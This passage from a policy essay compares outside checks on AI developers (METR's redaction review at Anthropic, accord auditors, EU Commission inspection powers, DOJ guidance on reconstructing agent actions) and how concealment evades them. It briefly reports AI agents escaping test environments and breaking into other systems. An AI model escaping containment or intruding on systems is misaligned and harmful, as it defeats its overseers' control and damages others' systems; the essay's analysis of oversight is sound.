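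The table is rather like a privilege log, which lists documents for an opponent without revealing their contents. LinkedIn's subscribers received no such list of the documents the company's search excluded. METR resembles a special master, since it read material the public may not see. But a judge can order a company to open its files to a special master, while METR needed Anthropic's permission.

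METR's access revealed a difference that the public could not have seen. Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 stated that the speed-up from AI had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

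The public statement may have been correct, but it omitted the doubt that mattered most to a reader wondering how close Anthropic was to two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

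The arrangement has improved. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence. By November, METR was describing every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

That did not satisfy a committee of the British House of Commons, which wrote to Anthropic on November 27 about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied to the committee's chair and refused to provide the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The danger of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from legislators, who aren't competitors and could read it in confidence, although a leak would still be a risk.

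### Auditors, prosecutors and the European Commission

More developers will soon have outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire them by December 31 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards apply. The companies will hire their own auditors, which raises the same concern as the Broiler Chicken order, where the producing party chose the expert who checked its search.

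Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models without being invited and restrict their access to the European market (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). It can fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents, appoint independent experts, and request access to a model's source code for an evaluation. It can punish a provider for giving incomplete as well as false information.

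A large fine may deter very little if the Commission seldom finds what a provider hides. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion. If the chance of detection were 8%, as in the example of the 50 hidden documents, that fine would deter concealment only when the gain was less than about €130 million.

A provider may also be able to argue that an incident falls outside the law. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models, after AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, these incidents legally belong in the excluded set, and a provider can put them there without mislabeling them.

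On December 3, the US Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance for federal prosecutors on judging how companies that develop or use AI try to comply with the law. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions and warnings, and of the system's actions. They should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct what an AI agent did across several systems, including other companies' systems.

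Robinson links this part of the guidance directly to discovery, noting that it concerns the teams who manage electronic evidence. But the memo creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require any particular method of keeping records. Poor records are therefore not an offense in themselves, though prosecutors may count them against a company when judging its compliance program.

The memo also gives companies a reason to look for their own failures. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes its statement that detection leading to timely repair and self-reporting "can strongly support" a finding that a program worked. This gives companies less to lose by being honest, which may help when the chance of detection is too low for penalties to work, though a company that expects its worst incident to stay hidden still has little reason to report it.

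| Check | Who selects the evidence | Who sees what the developer leaves out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, within the access Anthropic allows | METR sees what Anthropic redacts from publication, but not what Anthropic withholds from METR | None, apart from damage to Anthropic's reputation |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Depends on the standards and each auditor's contract | Possibly the auditor | None in the voluntary accord itself |
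| European Commission | The provider at first, then the Commission if it evaluates the model | The Commission and its experts, if the law applies | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US prosecutors | Prosecutors, once they open an investigation | Prosecutors, if the records still exist | Weak records may count against the company; penalties for any underlying crime |

All four depend on someone having kept the records. The memo therefore asks prosecutors to consider whether a company had good reason to choose zero data retention, under which the provider of an AI model doesn't store prompts and answers after processing them. This choice may protect customers' privacy, but it also removes a copy that the company doesn't control, and such a copy is often what exposes a false account of events. The publishers suing OpenAI could obtain 20 million conversations only because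 OpenAI had kept them.
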